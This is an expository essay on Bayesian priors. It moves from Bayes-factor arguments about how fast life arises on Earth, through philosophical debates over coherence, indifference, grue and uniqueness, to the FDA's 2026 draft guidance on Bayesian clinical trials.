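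Brewer and colleagues conclude that the early start does not rule out pessimistic possibilities. In their view, the formulas differ in which facts count as data and which as background knowledge, and the earlier likelihoods are not wrong. They use a start at 0.5 billion years instead of the date implied by LUCA, so part of the contrast with Kipping's "strong evidence" comes from the dates. The table separates the effect of the date from that of the likelihood by applying each likelihood to the same four dates. It compares very high rates with very low ones, except in the last column, where the best-supported rate replaces the very high one. The low rates are still high enough for life to exist somewhere.

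| Evidence for life, in billions of years after the Earth became habitable | Spiegel and Turner, with 3 billion years allowed | Kipping's minimum | Brewer and colleagues, with T = 5.3 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 (microfossils) | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.50 (date used by Brewer and colleagues) | 6.0 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| 0.30 (carbon traces) | 9.9 | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| 0.20 (LUCA) | 14.7 | 13.0 | 9.6 |

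For any given date, the largest factor is only about one and a half times the smallest. But replacing the microfossils with LUCA raises every factor more than fourfold, so the rise from 2.8 to 13 in Kipping's results comes entirely from new data. The 13 is still lower than the 15 that Spiegel and Turner obtained from their optimistic dates before anyone had dated LUCA to 4.2 billion years ago, and they described 15 as borderline.

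### Is our existence evidence?

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the mere existence of life on Earth is no evidence of how easily life arises. Anyone who considers the question is already on a planet with life, so the evidence has a probability of 1 whether life arises easily or not. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, objects that this reasoning would make any known fact useless as evidence, including the orbit of Mercury that supported Einstein's theory. He recommends using the probability of life on Earth before it arose, which he takes to be near 1 if life usually arises much faster than planets become uninhabitable, and below 1/10 if it usually takes much longer. This gives a Bayes factor above 10 without using life's early start. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) gives the same reply to Carter.

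Whitmire compares this to a person who infers from her own existence that her parents were probably not using contraception. The analogy is weaker than it looks because, if there are enough planets, somebody will exist to ask the question even if life is very rare, and will always be on a planet where life arose. The first factor in Brewer and colleagues' likelihood accounts for this by depending only on whether life exists anywhere. They reject a rule that, like Whitmire's, makes the probability of the evidence proportional to the chance of life on each planet when that chance is small. Under that rule, a person who started from a logarithmic prior and knew nothing of astronomy could be 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand.

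### From 13 to 1 to a probability

Kipping's "odds ratio" of 13 to 1 is a Bayes factor, which must be multiplied by the prior odds to give posterior odds. Someone who starts with even odds between fast and slow ends with a 93% probability that life arises quickly. Someone who starts at 1 to 100 against fast ends at about 12%, and someone who starts at 1 to a million is still almost certain that life arises slowly. Kipping says in his 2020 paper that the Bayes factor equals the posterior odds only if neither hypothesis is favored beforehand. Whitmire likewise needs equal priors to turn his factor of 10 into a probability of 0.91.

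Even odds are hard to justify by ignorance alone. The widest logarithmic prior covers 25 powers of ten, of which only three lie above a rate of 1. If those three count as fast and the rest as slow, the prior odds are 3 to 22, and a Bayes factor of 13 raises the probability of a fast rate from 12% to 64%. A convincing chemical account of how life began could provide better-founded prior odds, but none exists yet. *From Little Red Dots to Living Worlds* (November 2026), a paper on where life might have arisen in the early universe, still treats the probability of abiogenesis as unmeasured, with no lower bound from the data. Kipping acknowledges that even a high rate on planets like the early Earth would not make life common if such planets are rare.

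### A second origin of life

Life that arose independently somewhere else would be much better evidence than an earlier date on Earth. Observers have to find life on their own planet, but they do not have to find it on another. Chen and Kipping consider a survey of distant planets for signs of life the most direct way to measure the rate, and Spiegel and Turner work through a discovery on Mars. They assume that Mars was habitable for half a billion years, that the same rate applied there, and that life did not travel between the planets. Their likelihood is then multiplied by

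1 − exp(−0.5λ)

which approaches zero as the rate does, so very low rates no longer keep a fixed share of support. With the optimistic dates for the Earth and a logarithmic prior, the probability of a rate below 1 per billion years would fall to about 1%, whether the lowest rate allowed was 10⁻³ or 10⁻²².

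## Is every coherent prior rational?

One biologist may give even odds that life arises quickly on planets like Earth, while another gives odds of a million to one against it. Both can be coherent, and the evidence is unlikely to settle their disagreement soon. Subjective Bayesians think neither has made a mistake. Their critics think rationality requires more than coherence, but they disagree about what else it requires.

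### Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage

Keynes held that logical relations of probability connect propositions, and that people can perceive at least some of them. Frank Ramsey replied in 1926 that he could not perceive any, and he suspected that others couldn't either, because they agreed so little about them. *The subjective theory* (Gillies, 2000) quotes his complaint that nobody claims to know the relation between propositions as simple as "This is red" and "That is blue". Ramsey instead measured a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. For example, he wrote that whenever we go to the station, we are betting that a train will run.

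De Finetti reached a similar view independently in Italy by 1928. Ramsey allowed that some probabilities, such as those in physics, might be objective, but de Finetti thought none were. In the 1974 preface quoted in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, he says that probabilistic reasoning "merely stems from our being uncertain about something", whether the future or a forgotten past. Some opinions can still be better than others. De Finetti had his students state betting prices on Italian football matches, and invited the porter to join in. Gillies reports that the porter, who knew the most about football, nearly always did best.

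Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) starts with axioms about how a person should choose. One is that if she would prefer an option whether or not it rains, she should prefer it before she knows the weather. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey his axioms chooses as if she had a single set of probabilities and maximized her expected satisfaction. *Unsolicited Discussion on Statistics, Epistemology, and Objective Bayesianism* quotes his complaint that objectivist views offer no measure of how far to trust a particular proposition.

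### The Dutch book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person finds acceptable one by one, but that together guarantee her a loss. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. She will pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that pays $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she spends $105 to get $100 and loses $5. If her two credences added up to 0.95, she would lose $5 by selling both tickets for a total of $95.

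Ramsey and de Finetti showed that a bookmaker can't guarantee himself a profit against someone with coherent credences. If he trades with her at her prices, his expected gain according to her credences is zero, so he can't profit in every possible case.

A similar argument supports conditionalization. In the screening example, a woman had a credence of 9.81% that her test would be positive, and a credence of 9.17% in cancer supposing that it was. Suppose she plans to jump to 50% if it is positive. A bookmaker who knows her plan can offer three bets:

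- She sells him, for $9.17, a ticket that pays $100 if she has cancer. The sale is off if the test is negative.
- She buys from him, for $1.96, a ticket that pays $20 if the test is positive.
- If it is positive, she buys from him, for $50, a ticket that pays $100 if she has cancer.

Each bet is fair by her credence at the time. If the test is negative, she loses $1.96. If it is positive, the two cancer tickets cancel out and she loses $22.79.

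The main objection to the betting argument is that losing money is a practical misfortune and doesn't show that a belief is badly supported. A person who never bets, or who sees the trap and declines the second ticket, loses nothing. Defenders answer that the bets only reveal an existing fault. The two $100 tickets are together worth exactly $100, so someone whose prices for them add up to $105 is valuing the same thing in two ways. This answer is convincing for simple bets, but it assumes that a package should be priced at the sum of its parts, which a critic of coherence may not accept.

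### The argument from accuracy

The philosopher James Joyce gave an argument in 1998 that doesn't rely on bets. He treated a credence as an estimate of a truth value, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. One common measure of inaccuracy is the sum of the squared errors. The table compares the incoherent credences above with a coherent pair.

| Credence in the claim | Credence in its negation | Inaccuracy if the claim is true | Inaccuracy if it is false |
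|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.15250 | 1.05250 |
| 0.725 | 0.275 | 0.15125 | 1.05125 |

The coherent pair is more accurate whether or not the claim is true, so she can see in advance that her credences are needlessly inaccurate. When inaccuracy is measured by squared error, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever the truth is, and no coherent set does.

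The result depends on how error is measured. If one adds up the plain errors instead of their squares, the total across the two cases is always 2, whatever the two credences are. Any gain in one case brings an equal loss in the other, so no pair beats another in both. Defenders of the argument exclude this measure because it rewards unfounded certainty. By her own estimate, a person with a credence of 0.7 could reduce her average plain error by raising it to 1. That is a good reason, but it means the argument rests on a view about what people should aim for in their credences, as well as on mathematics.

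Neither argument favors one coherent prior over another.

### Chance without chances

De Finetti had to explain why some probabilities look objective. For example, physicists do not treat the probability that an atom of a uranium isotope decays within a year as a matter of opinion. His explanation uses exchangeability, the judgement that the order of the results does not affect their probability.

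Suppose someone judges an endless series of coin tosses exchangeable. De Finetti proved that there is then exactly one distribution p over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that

P(a particular sequence with h heads and t tails) = ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^t p(θ) dθ

for every h and t (p may include lumps of probability on single values). The right-hand side is what a believer in chances would calculate for a coin with an unknown chance θ and a prior p. If p is flat, for example, each sequence of two heads and a tail has a probability of 1/12.

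A person who denies that coins have chances can still use priors and posteriors. For her, θ stands for the long-run proportion of heads, and p summarizes her opinions about the tosses. If many people judge the tosses exchangeable and none of them has an extreme p, a long series of results will bring their probabilities close together, and they may then mistake the shared value for a property of the coin. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*, says that exchangeability links frequency to degree of belief, and that statisticians found subjectivism credible only after de Finetti had made this link.

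De Finetti's theorem applies only to exchangeable sequences that could continue forever. If an urn holds one black and one white ball, two draws without replacement are exchangeable, but no distribution over θ, the chance of drawing black, gives each of the two possible orders a probability of ½.

A more serious difficulty is that exchangeability is itself an opinion that data cannot overturn. Suppose a coin has alternated between heads and tails for 1,000 tosses. Someone who started with a flat prior on p and judged the tosses exchangeable must still give heads a probability of ½ on the next toss, because her prediction depends only on the totals of heads and tails. Someone who believes in chances can say she was wrong to assume that the tosses were independent and had the same chance of heads. De Finetti could say only that other people, or she herself on reflection, might prefer a different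 prior.

### Does anything go?

Carnap faced the choice that Boole had raised for balls in an urn, and coherence does not settle it. His measure m† makes every sequence of observations equally probable, while m* makes every total equally probable. The table gives the probabilities under both measures for two ravens.

| First raven | Second raven | m† | m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1/4 | 1/3 |
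| Black | Not black | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Not black | Black | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Not black | Not black | 1/4 | 1/3 |

If the first raven is black, the probability that the second is black stays at ½ under m† but rises to 2/3 under m*. After ten black ravens, the probability that the next is black is 11/12 under m*, matching the rule of succession, but still ½ under m†. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan (2010) note in *Two Dogmas of Strong Objective Bayesianism* that m† does not allow learning from experience. Yet both priors are coherent, and both give every finite sequence of ravens a positive probability, so they satisfy Cromwell's rule for anything a person could observe.

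A person can even be counter-inductive. After seeing n ravens, of which s were black, she might give the next one a probability of (n − s + 1)/(n + 2) of being black. Ten black ravens would reduce that probability from ½ to 1/12. She would be coherent, because any rule that assigns a probability to each next observation defines a consistent set of probabilities for the whole series. She couldn't use this rule if she judged an endless series of ravens exchangeable, because a run of black ravens could then never lower her probability that the next one is black. But coherence doesn't require her to make that judgment.

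A common subjective Bayesian reply, that opinions merge as shared evidence accumulates, doesn't work for m†. In de Finetti's terms, m* is a flat prior on the proportion of black ravens, and m† puts all its probability on exactly one half. Someone who uses m† is certain that half of all ravens will be black in the long run, so nothing she sees can move her toward the opinion of someone with a flat prior.

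Another reply compares Bayesian reasoning to deductive logic. Logic determines what follows from premises but does not choose them. According to the philosopher Colin Howson, the laws of probability likewise determine what follows from a prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the comparison can also be used against subjectivists, because philosophers have built substantive theories of induction on top of deductive logic, and nobody thinks logic makes those theories unnecessary.

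Hardly any subjective Bayesian would call m† a sensible way to think about ravens. The dispute is over whether a person who uses it is irrational or only unwise, and whether any general rule explains her mistake. Ramsey went beyond coherence at the end of his 1926 essay, where he judged habits of reasoning by how often they lead to true beliefs. The habit of expecting nature to be regular does well by that standard.

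### Must a person keep the prior she has?

Some critics of norms beyond coherence argue that a person who already has a coherent prior cannot change it to satisfy such a norm, because conditionalization forbids changing credences without new evidence. Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, replies that this argument would rule out almost every Bayesian view, including many that subjectivists accept. He adds that norms of rationality describe an ideal and do not determine which norm a person should break when she has already fallen short of it. De Finetti and Savage, both subjectivists, advised people who think of a new theory to reassign their credences as if they had considered it from the beginning.

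### Matching known chances

The least controversial addition is the Principal Principle, which the philosopher David Lewis named in 1980. If a person knows that the chance of an event E is c, her credence in E should be c:

P(E | the chance of E is c, and A) = c

Here A is any other admissible information, which roughly means information that bears on E only through E's chance. Information about a coin's weight and shape is admissible, but a reliable report of how it landed isn't.

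Under the principle, a person who is sure that a coin is fair but has a credence of 0.9 in heads is irrational, although her credences may be coherent. The principle also explains why people with different priors can use the same likelihoods. If one hypothesis is that a coin's chance of heads is 0.4 and another that it is 0.6, everybody who accepts the principle will multiply their priors for these hypotheses by 0.4 and 0.6 respectively after seeing heads. But the principle doesn't determine those priors, so it doesn't help with the first of the ravens. De Finetti thought statisticians could do without it, because an exchangeable prior gives the same calculations.

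Many subjective Bayesians accept the principle but reject the principle of indifference. In 2015 James Hawthorne and three colleagues argued that this combination is inconsistent. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is x, and F is a claim about some unrelated subject. They hold that learning "the coin lands heads if and only if F is true" is admissible. If so, the credence in heads must stay at x. Writing f for the credence in F, and treating F as independent of the toss, this requires

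xf/[xf + (1 − x)(1 − f)] = x

which is true only if f is ½, for any x between 0 and 1. A person with no information about F would therefore have to be indifferent about it.

*The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) rejects their conclusion. The weak point is the assumption about admissibility. If someone who is 90% confident of F learns that a fair coin landed heads if and only if F is true, she has learned something about how the coin landed and should become 90% confident of heads. This information is admissible only for a person whose credence in F is ½, so it can't be used to prove that her credence must be ½.

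### Carnap's continuum and "grue"

Carnap later placed m† and m* on a single scale. If there are k possible outcomes, and one has occurred s times in n trials, his rule gives the probability that it occurs next as

(s + λ/k)/(n + λ)

The number λ measures how slowly a person learns. For ravens that are either black or not, the rule is the same as using a Beta(λ/2, λ/2) prior, so λ is the prior sample size. After ten black ravens, the probability that the next is black is 92% if λ is 2 (which gives m*), 75% if it is 10, and 55% if it is 100. As λ grows without limit, the rule approaches m†. If λ is zero, a single black raven makes a person certain that the next will be black. Carnap defended this family of rules mostly on grounds of symmetry, but he found no argument for any particular value of λ.

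Carnap's symmetries also depend on language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in the 1950s to show why this matters. Adapting his definition, call a thing grue if it is green and somebody examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before 2050. Suppose the ten emeralds examined so far have all been green. They have also all been grue. With λ at 2, Carnap's rule gives a probability of 11/12 that the first new emerald examined in 2050 will be green. Applied to "grue", the rule gives the same probability that this emerald will be grue, and therefore blue, so the two probabilities add up to more than 1.

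Whether the definition of "grue" mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date is not a good reason to exclude it. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart, "bleen", would define "green" as grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise, so for them the definition of "green" would mention a date. Goodman argued that we should generalize with words that people have used successfully for a long time.

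De Finetti's theorem implies that anyone who learns from emeralds has already favored one way of describing them. A person can judge an endless series of emeralds exchangeable with respect to "green" or with respect to "grue". If many of them come before 2050 and many after, she can judge them exchangeable with respect to both only if she is certain that exactly half are green in the long run, in which case she learns nothing from the emeralds she sees.

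### Williamson's objective Bayesianism

Jon Williamson, a contemporary defender of objective Bayesianism, adds two norms to coherence. Credences should fit what a person knows, including known frequencies, and otherwise they should be as non-committal as possible, which usually means maximizing entropy. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan illustrate this with an example from Jakob Bernoulli. Three ships leave port, and news arrives that one has sunk. A person who knows nothing else should give each ship a probability of 1/3 of having sunk. If she remembers that one ship was old and in poor condition, that knowledge takes priority, and she should think that ship the most likely to have sunk.

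For ravens, the most non-committal distribution is m†, which gives every sequence the same probability, so a person who started with it and conditionalized would never learn. Williamson avoids this by using observed frequencies directly. After seeing many black ravens, a person must have a high credence that the next will be black, and she starts again from the most non-committal credences that meet this requirement. This allows her to learn, but it requires giving up conditionalization as a general rule. Someone must also decide how close a credence has to be to a frequency based on only ten ravens.

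Bandyopadhyay and Brittan object to the claim that two people with the same background knowledge must have the same credences. They doubt that anyone can say what counts as the same background knowledge without assuming the conclusion. Language is also a problem for Williamson, since the most non-committal distribution depends on how one lists the possibilities. He replies that people adapt their language to the world, so their language is itself some evidence about the world.

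### Simplicity

Many scientists think that simpler theories deserve higher priors. Wrinch and Jeffreys argued for this in the 1920s, and Bandyopadhyay and Brittan defend it as an objective norm. They assign k = 1 to a straight line, 2 to a quadratic and 3 to a cubic, and list several priors that favor the simpler curves, including ones proportional to 2^(−k), e^(−k) and n^(−k/2), where n is the number of data points.

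These priors give the same order but different odds. With 100 data points, they favor the straight line over the cubic by 4 to 1, 7.4 to 1 and 100 to 1. If the data then favor the cubic by a Bayes factor of 20, the posterior favors the cubic under the first two priors but still favors the line, by 5 to 1, under the third. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan accept that their norm does not determine a unique prior.

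Giving a straight line a higher prior than a quadratic can also be incoherent. Every straight line is a quadratic whose squared term has a coefficient of zero, and a hypothesis cannot be more probable than one it implies. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan avoid this problem by defining a quadratic as a curve whose squared term has a nonzero coefficient. The comparison is then coherent, but it requires more confidence that the coefficient is exactly zero than that it isn't, and, as with vitamin E, that isn't always believable.

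Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, proposed the most general simplicity prior in the 1960s. It assigns each string of data the probability that a computer's output would begin with that string if coin tosses determined the computer's program, with heads for 1 and tails for 0. A particular program of L bits has a probability of 2^(−L), so data that a short program can produce get a high probability. The prior covers every pattern that a computer could generate, and forecasts based on it converge to the right ones whenever a computer could simulate the source of the data.

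The prior depends on the choice of computer. If a program of c bits lets one machine simulate another, the first machine's probability for any data is at least 2^(−c) times the second's. This hardly matters for large amounts of data, because c stays fixed while the evidence grows. But if c is 100 bits, the two machines can differ by a factor of about 10³⁰, and offsetting that would take about 30 independent observations, each with a Bayes factor of 10. A machine could also have "grue" as a basic instruction and need a longer program for "green". People usually choose a machine that seems natural to them. That is reasonable, but it brings back Carnap's problem in another form. Nobody can calculate the prior exactly either, because no general method can determine which programs will eventually print the data.

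### Priors that can find the truth

Lin places requirements on posteriors and works backwards to find which priors can meet them. In 1970, Abner Shimony proposed the modest requirement that every hypothesis a person takes seriously must be able to become more probable than not given some possible evidence. A stronger requirement is that credence in the true hypothesis should approach 1 as the evidence grows.

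Take the question of whether all ravens are black. Let q be the prior probability that they are, and rᵢ the prior probability that the i-th raven is the first exception. Then

P(all black | the first n are black) = q/(q + rₙ₊₁ + rₙ₊₂ + …)

if q and all the r's add up to 1. Suppose q is 0.1 and the r's share the other 0.9, each half as large as the one before. After ten black ravens, the probability that all are black is 99%. Both m† and m* fail even Shimony's requirement for an endless series of ravens, because they make q zero.

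Without countable additivity, q and the r's may add up to less than 1. If q is 0.1 and the r's add up to only 0.5, the probability that all ravens are black can never rise above 0.1/(1 − 0.5), or 20%. Traditional Bayesians assume countable additivity and derive convergence from it. Lin instead starts from convergence and derives countable additivity for this case, so he doesn't have to defend it as a general law.

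Lin also thinks this approach can justify a preference for simplicity. Suppose someone wants to learn the shape of an unknown curve from noisy data, without assuming that it is a line or a quadratic. Curves with 2^k steps of equal width can approximate almost any shape if k is large enough. Lin uses a 1998 theorem of Diaconis and Freedman to argue that, if her prior is countably additive and covers all the step curves, her posterior is guaranteed to converge to the true curve only if her prior probability for k falls faster than 1/2^k, and even faster than 1/k!. Coherence alone doesn't require this, and Lin claims objective Bayesians would want the probabilities as flat as possible. Jeffreys is an exception because he favored simple laws, but the criticism is fair to anyone who applies indifference to an infinite list of models.

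Critics of such norms object that nobody lives to see the long run. Lin compares the long run to an imaginary case in epistemology, such as a brain in a vat that receives false experiences. Nobody rejects that case for being unrealistic. Similarly, we can judge that a person who has seen an enormous number of black ravens should be confident that all ravens are black. Conditionalization then restricts the prior she may have today.

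Requiring a prior to converge on the truth can still be a very weak restriction. Suppose the prior probability q that all ravens are black is one in a million, and let rᵢ be the prior probability that the first non-black raven is the i-th observed. If each rᵢ is half the one before, 20 black ravens are enough to make "all black" more probable than not. If rᵢ falls in proportion to 1/[i(i + 1)], it takes about a million. Both priors are sure to converge on the truth, so the requirement gives no reason to prefer the faster one.

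For some questions, no prior can meet the stronger requirement, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia includes the words "if possible" in its statement of the norm. Suppose a person wants to know whether exceptions, meaning non-black ravens, will ever stop appearing. She could see black ravens until she is 90% confident that the exceptions have stopped, then see another exception, and so on forever. If she never becomes confident, she fails in the case where they really have stopped. In *Objectivity and Bias*, Belot argues that Bayesians cannot be suitably humble about their prospects in some problems where guaranteed convergence is impossible. A person with a countably additive prior is certain that she will converge to the truth about the exceptions, although there are series of ravens on which she will not.

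### Does the evidence permit only one credence?

Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence permits exactly one credence in any proposition, and permissivists deny it. In *Impermissive Bayesianism*, Meacham (2014) traces Uniqueness to Roger White and Richard Feldman.

White (2005) imagines a juror who has heard all the evidence, and supposes that it permits her to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. She could then take a pill that gives her one of these beliefs at random, and her belief would be permitted by the evidence, just as if she had thought carefully. If that is absurd, the evidence must favor one answer. White also asks how she can keep trusting her belief once she accepts that the opposite belief would have been just as rational.

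Permissivists reply that she would expect the pill to make her credence less accurate. Suppose the evidence and her prior give her a credence of 0.8 in guilt, and the pill would change it to 0.6, which someone with a different prior could rationally hold. By her present credence, her expected squared error is 0.16 if she stays at 0.8 and 0.20 if she moves to 0.6, so she has a reason to stay at 0.8 even though she admits that the other person is rational. White can answer that the other person would make the same calculation in favor of 0.6, and that she trusts her own prior only because it happens to be hers. Hanson's argument about the origins of priors also challenges her trust in her own prior.

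Another reply is that people may reasonably differ in how cautious they are. After ten black ravens, Carnap's rule gives a 92% probability that the next raven is black if λ is 2, and 75% if λ is 10. Someone who uses 2 learns faster if ravens are nearly all alike, while someone who uses 10 makes smaller mistakes if they are mixed. It is hard to believe that only one value of λ is rational. This example favors permissivists more than the trial does, because both people agree that the next raven will probably be black. A person could accept such small differences and still agree with White that the same evidence cannot permit both belief and disbelief.

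Meacham says that the division between permissive and impermissive Bayesians mirrors the one between subjective and objective Bayesians. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates the two because the subjective–objective dispute is about which norms we can state, while the other is about how many credences are permissible, even if we can't state the norms that select them. Carnap was an objective Bayesian who required much more than coherence, but his later work allowed many priors. The Encyclopedia also holds that Jaynes and Williamson are not committed to uniqueness, the view that the evidence permits only one credence, although Bandyopadhyay and Brittan quote a 2005 passage in which Williamson says that only one value should count as rational. Conversely, a person could believe that the evidence at a trial supports exactly one credence in guilt, but doubt that the jury could ever find it using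 the principle of indifference or any other rule. Subjective Bayesians, however, must reject uniqueness because they permit every coherent prior.

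## How should scientists choose and defend a prior?

In 2006 the journal *Bayesian Analysis* published two position papers with replies. James Berger argued for default priors in most applied work, as long as statisticians have studied how those priors behave. Michael Goldstein, a statistician who works with computer models of complicated physical systems, argued that priors should express the judgement of subject experts. Each accepted that the other's method has its uses. They disagreed mainly about how to use an expert's limited time and how much a reader should have to take on trust.

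### Berger and Goldstein

Berger learned how hard it is to get priors from experts in his first large Bayesian study, a study of the fuel economy of cars with about 3,000 parameters. Some parameters had almost no data, so his team asked engineers for their opinions. The engineers knew statistics but still needed long and expensive training. Their first distributions were so narrow that different engineers' priors almost never overlapped, and some engineers were confused about what a positive correlation meant. Where there were data, the team used default priors and saved the engineers' time for building the model. Berger (2006) reports in his *Rejoinder* that in later work on computer models, his group consistently used default priors for about 15 unknowns for every one whose prior was based on judgement.

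Berger also thought default priors were easier to trust. The fuel study was relevant to government regulation, and the parameters with default priors were the most politically contentious ones. Readers of a published analysis can see an expert's prior but not the long discussions that produced it, so they have to trust that somebody did the work well. They have much less to check if the prior is a default that statisticians have already tested. Researchers still face this problem. A participant in *All About That Bayes* (2026), a focus group of software engineering researchers, said that reporting a Bayesian analysis takes at least one or two pages of a conference paper.

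Goldstein's best examples are computer models. A simulation of a complicated system is never an exact copy of it, so somebody has to judge how far its output may be from the truth. No formal rule can supply that figure, because the error depends on what the programmers left out. Goldstein also thought scientific progress as a whole is best understood as a matter of informed judgement. If a man does well in a test of extrasensory perception, the conclusion a scientist should draw depends on how probable she thought such powers were before the test.

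Berger agreed about Harry, but he wanted the report of the experiment to keep the Bayes factor separate from anyone's opinion about extrasensory perception. He compared this to an American trial, where, as he understood it, an expert witness may present the strength of the evidence but not a probability of guilt. He admitted that the separation is incomplete, because a Bayes factor depends on the prior for the size of the effect, and Bem and his critics disagreed about that prior.

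Even Goldstein found a full subjective analysis forbiddingly complex. He preferred a simpler method, Bayes linear analysis, in which the expert states only means, variances and covariances. For a single average, such as the doctor's estimate of blood pressure, the method gives the same weighted average of prior and data as before, without assuming a bell curve. Berger took Goldstein's preference as a sign that the standard subjective method is impractical, and added that it isn't coherent in practice either. Suppose a statistician has three hours with an expert on a problem with five parameters. If they spend all three hours on one parameter, they will almost certainly arrive at a different prior for it than if they divide the time among all five.

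Berger most harshly criticized people who do neither job properly. They call themselves subjectivists, use a vague prior that specialists know to be bad, and treat any objection as an attack on their right to an opinion. He guessed that 99% of people using Bayesian software would choose a "weakly informative" option if it had one, so that option should be a tested prior. The problems with the inverse-gamma prior in the eight schools example support his argument for testing default priors, but they don't justify leaving out what people know about the main quantity in a study. Berger accepted that subjective priors make sense for the important parameters, with defaults for the rest.

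### What physicists know

The physicist Giulio D'Agostini argued in 1999 that default priors suit physics badly because they leave out what physicists already know. Anyone who builds an experiment has a rough idea of the size of the quantity it will measure and of what the apparatus can detect.

Suppose an experiment measures a particle's mass as −5.4 units, with a standard error of 3.3. A mass can't be negative, so the measurement error must have been large. The usual default prior for a positive scale, 1/m, gives an improper posterior here, as it did for the variation between the eight schools. Suppose instead that one physicist considers every mass up to 30 units equally plausible, and another uses the positive half of a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10. Their 95% upper limits for the mass are 3.8 and 3.7 units, so rough knowledge was enough for a useful answer and its exact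 form made little difference.

D'Agostini's argument is convincing for the quantity an experiment was built to measure, but weaker for a model like Berger's, which has thousands of minor parameters that nobody has a considered opinion about.

### Replacing "objective" and "subjective"

In *Beyond Subjective and Objective in Statistics* (2017), Andrew Gelman and Christian Hennig proposed that statisticians stop using the words "subjective" and "objective". They replaced "objective" with transparency, consensus, impartiality, and correspondence to observable reality, and "subjective" with awareness of multiple perspectives and dependence on context. They added one more virtue, stability, which roughly means that a conclusion should hold under reasonable changes to the analysis.

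An analysis can have virtues from both lists. Berger's fuel study used the engineers' knowledge of the context and could be transparent about how it did so. The virtues can also conflict, since consensus favors a prior that everybody uses and context favors one made for the case. Gelman and Hennig give no formula for weighing them. Their lists are more useful for examining a particular prior, because scientists can check where its numbers came from and how changing them affects the result. Drug regulators have to make these checks before they can rely on a Bayesian trial.

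### The FDA's draft guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration published its draft guidance on Bayesian trials in January 2026. The agency had promised it to the industry in 2022, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). The guidance is not binding, and it was apparently still a draft in October 2026, when *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"* (2026) called it one. European regulators are further behind. The European Medicines Agency has published a concept paper and expects to follow it with a longer paper in 2028, according to Nafie in *RWE Collaborative Comment Letter on Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials*.

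The FDA describes a prior as information available before the study. It asks companies to fix and justify the prior in the trial's protocol. A company that wants to use outside evidence must set its criteria for choosing studies in advance, look for evidence both for and against the drug, and explain why it excluded any source. The FDA thinks it is sometimes better to settle the method before anyone on the team knows the earlier trials' results.

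For priors meant to add no information, the FDA says "no single approach is universally preferred to others." It warns that such a prior may unintentionally carry information when the parameter is expressed on another scale, and suggests using simulations to check how the prior behaves. A company therefore can't defend a default prior just by naming the rule that produced it.

The company must also say in advance what counts as success. The usual form is

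P(d > a | data) > c

where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. With a flat prior on a normal mean, a = 0 and c = 0.975 give the same decisions as an ordinary significance test that approves a useless drug 2.5% of the time. The frequency of such mistakes is called the type I error rate. With an informative prior, the FDA allows a company to interpret the posterior directly. If the probability of a benefit is 98%, there is a 2% chance that the drug doesn't work, and the question is whether that is acceptable for the disease.

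A direct interpretation is only as good as the prior, so the FDA distinguishes two uses of priors. Investigators put the analysis prior into Bayes' theorem when the results arrive. They use design priors beforehand to simulate what would happen if the drug's true effect followed some other distribution, including a pessimistic one. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (2026) explains why these simulations matter. An investigator who uses her own prior for both purposes will calculate a low risk of wrongly declaring success, but a more skeptical reviewer will calculate a higher risk for the same design. Even if they share a prior, a declaration of success becomes less reliable as the number of interim analyses grows, unless the investigator corrects for this.

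### Skeptical and enthusiastic priors

A skeptical prior gives low probability to large benefits. The FDA suggests considering one when closely related drugs have failed, or when a new drug is unlikely to be more than slightly better than an existing one, though it notes that this has not been standard practice. Gelman's blog post *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026) points out that people use the term both for a prior centred on zero, which gives most of its probability to small effects, and for a prior centred below zero, which gives harm a higher probability than benefit. He recommends the first as the default for clinical trials.

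Skeptical priors are useful when a trial can stop early. Suppose 200 patients take either a painkiller or a placebo and rate their relief on a 100-point scale. The difference between the group averages has a standard error of 4 points after the first 50 patients and 2 points after all 200. After 50 patients, average relief is 8.5 points higher in the painkiller group. With a flat prior, the probability of a benefit is already 98%. With a skeptical prior, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, it is only 83%, so the trial continues. If the difference is still 8.5 points after all 200 patients, the probability under the skeptical prior rises to 99.9%.

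Investigators can use an enthusiastic prior, which expects a benefit, to decide whether to abandon a trial as hopeless. They stop only if the early results are poor enough to discourage someone who started out hopeful.

### Borrowing from an earlier trial

A more ambitious approach builds the prior from previous trials. The FDA's first example is REBYOTA, a preparation of gut bacteria from donors' stool meant to prevent repeated infection with *Clostridioides difficile*. This bacterium is a common cause of diarrhea after antibiotic use. The main analysis of REBYOTA's final trial combined its data with data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial, and the FDA approved the product in 2022.

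Sahil Khanna and colleagues reported the final trial that year. Of the patients treated, 180 received REBYOTA and 87 received a placebo. The Bayesian model estimated that 70.6% of the REBYOTA group and 57.5% of the placebo group stayed free of infection for eight weeks. The posterior probability that REBYOTA was better was 99.1%, above the required level of about 97.5%.

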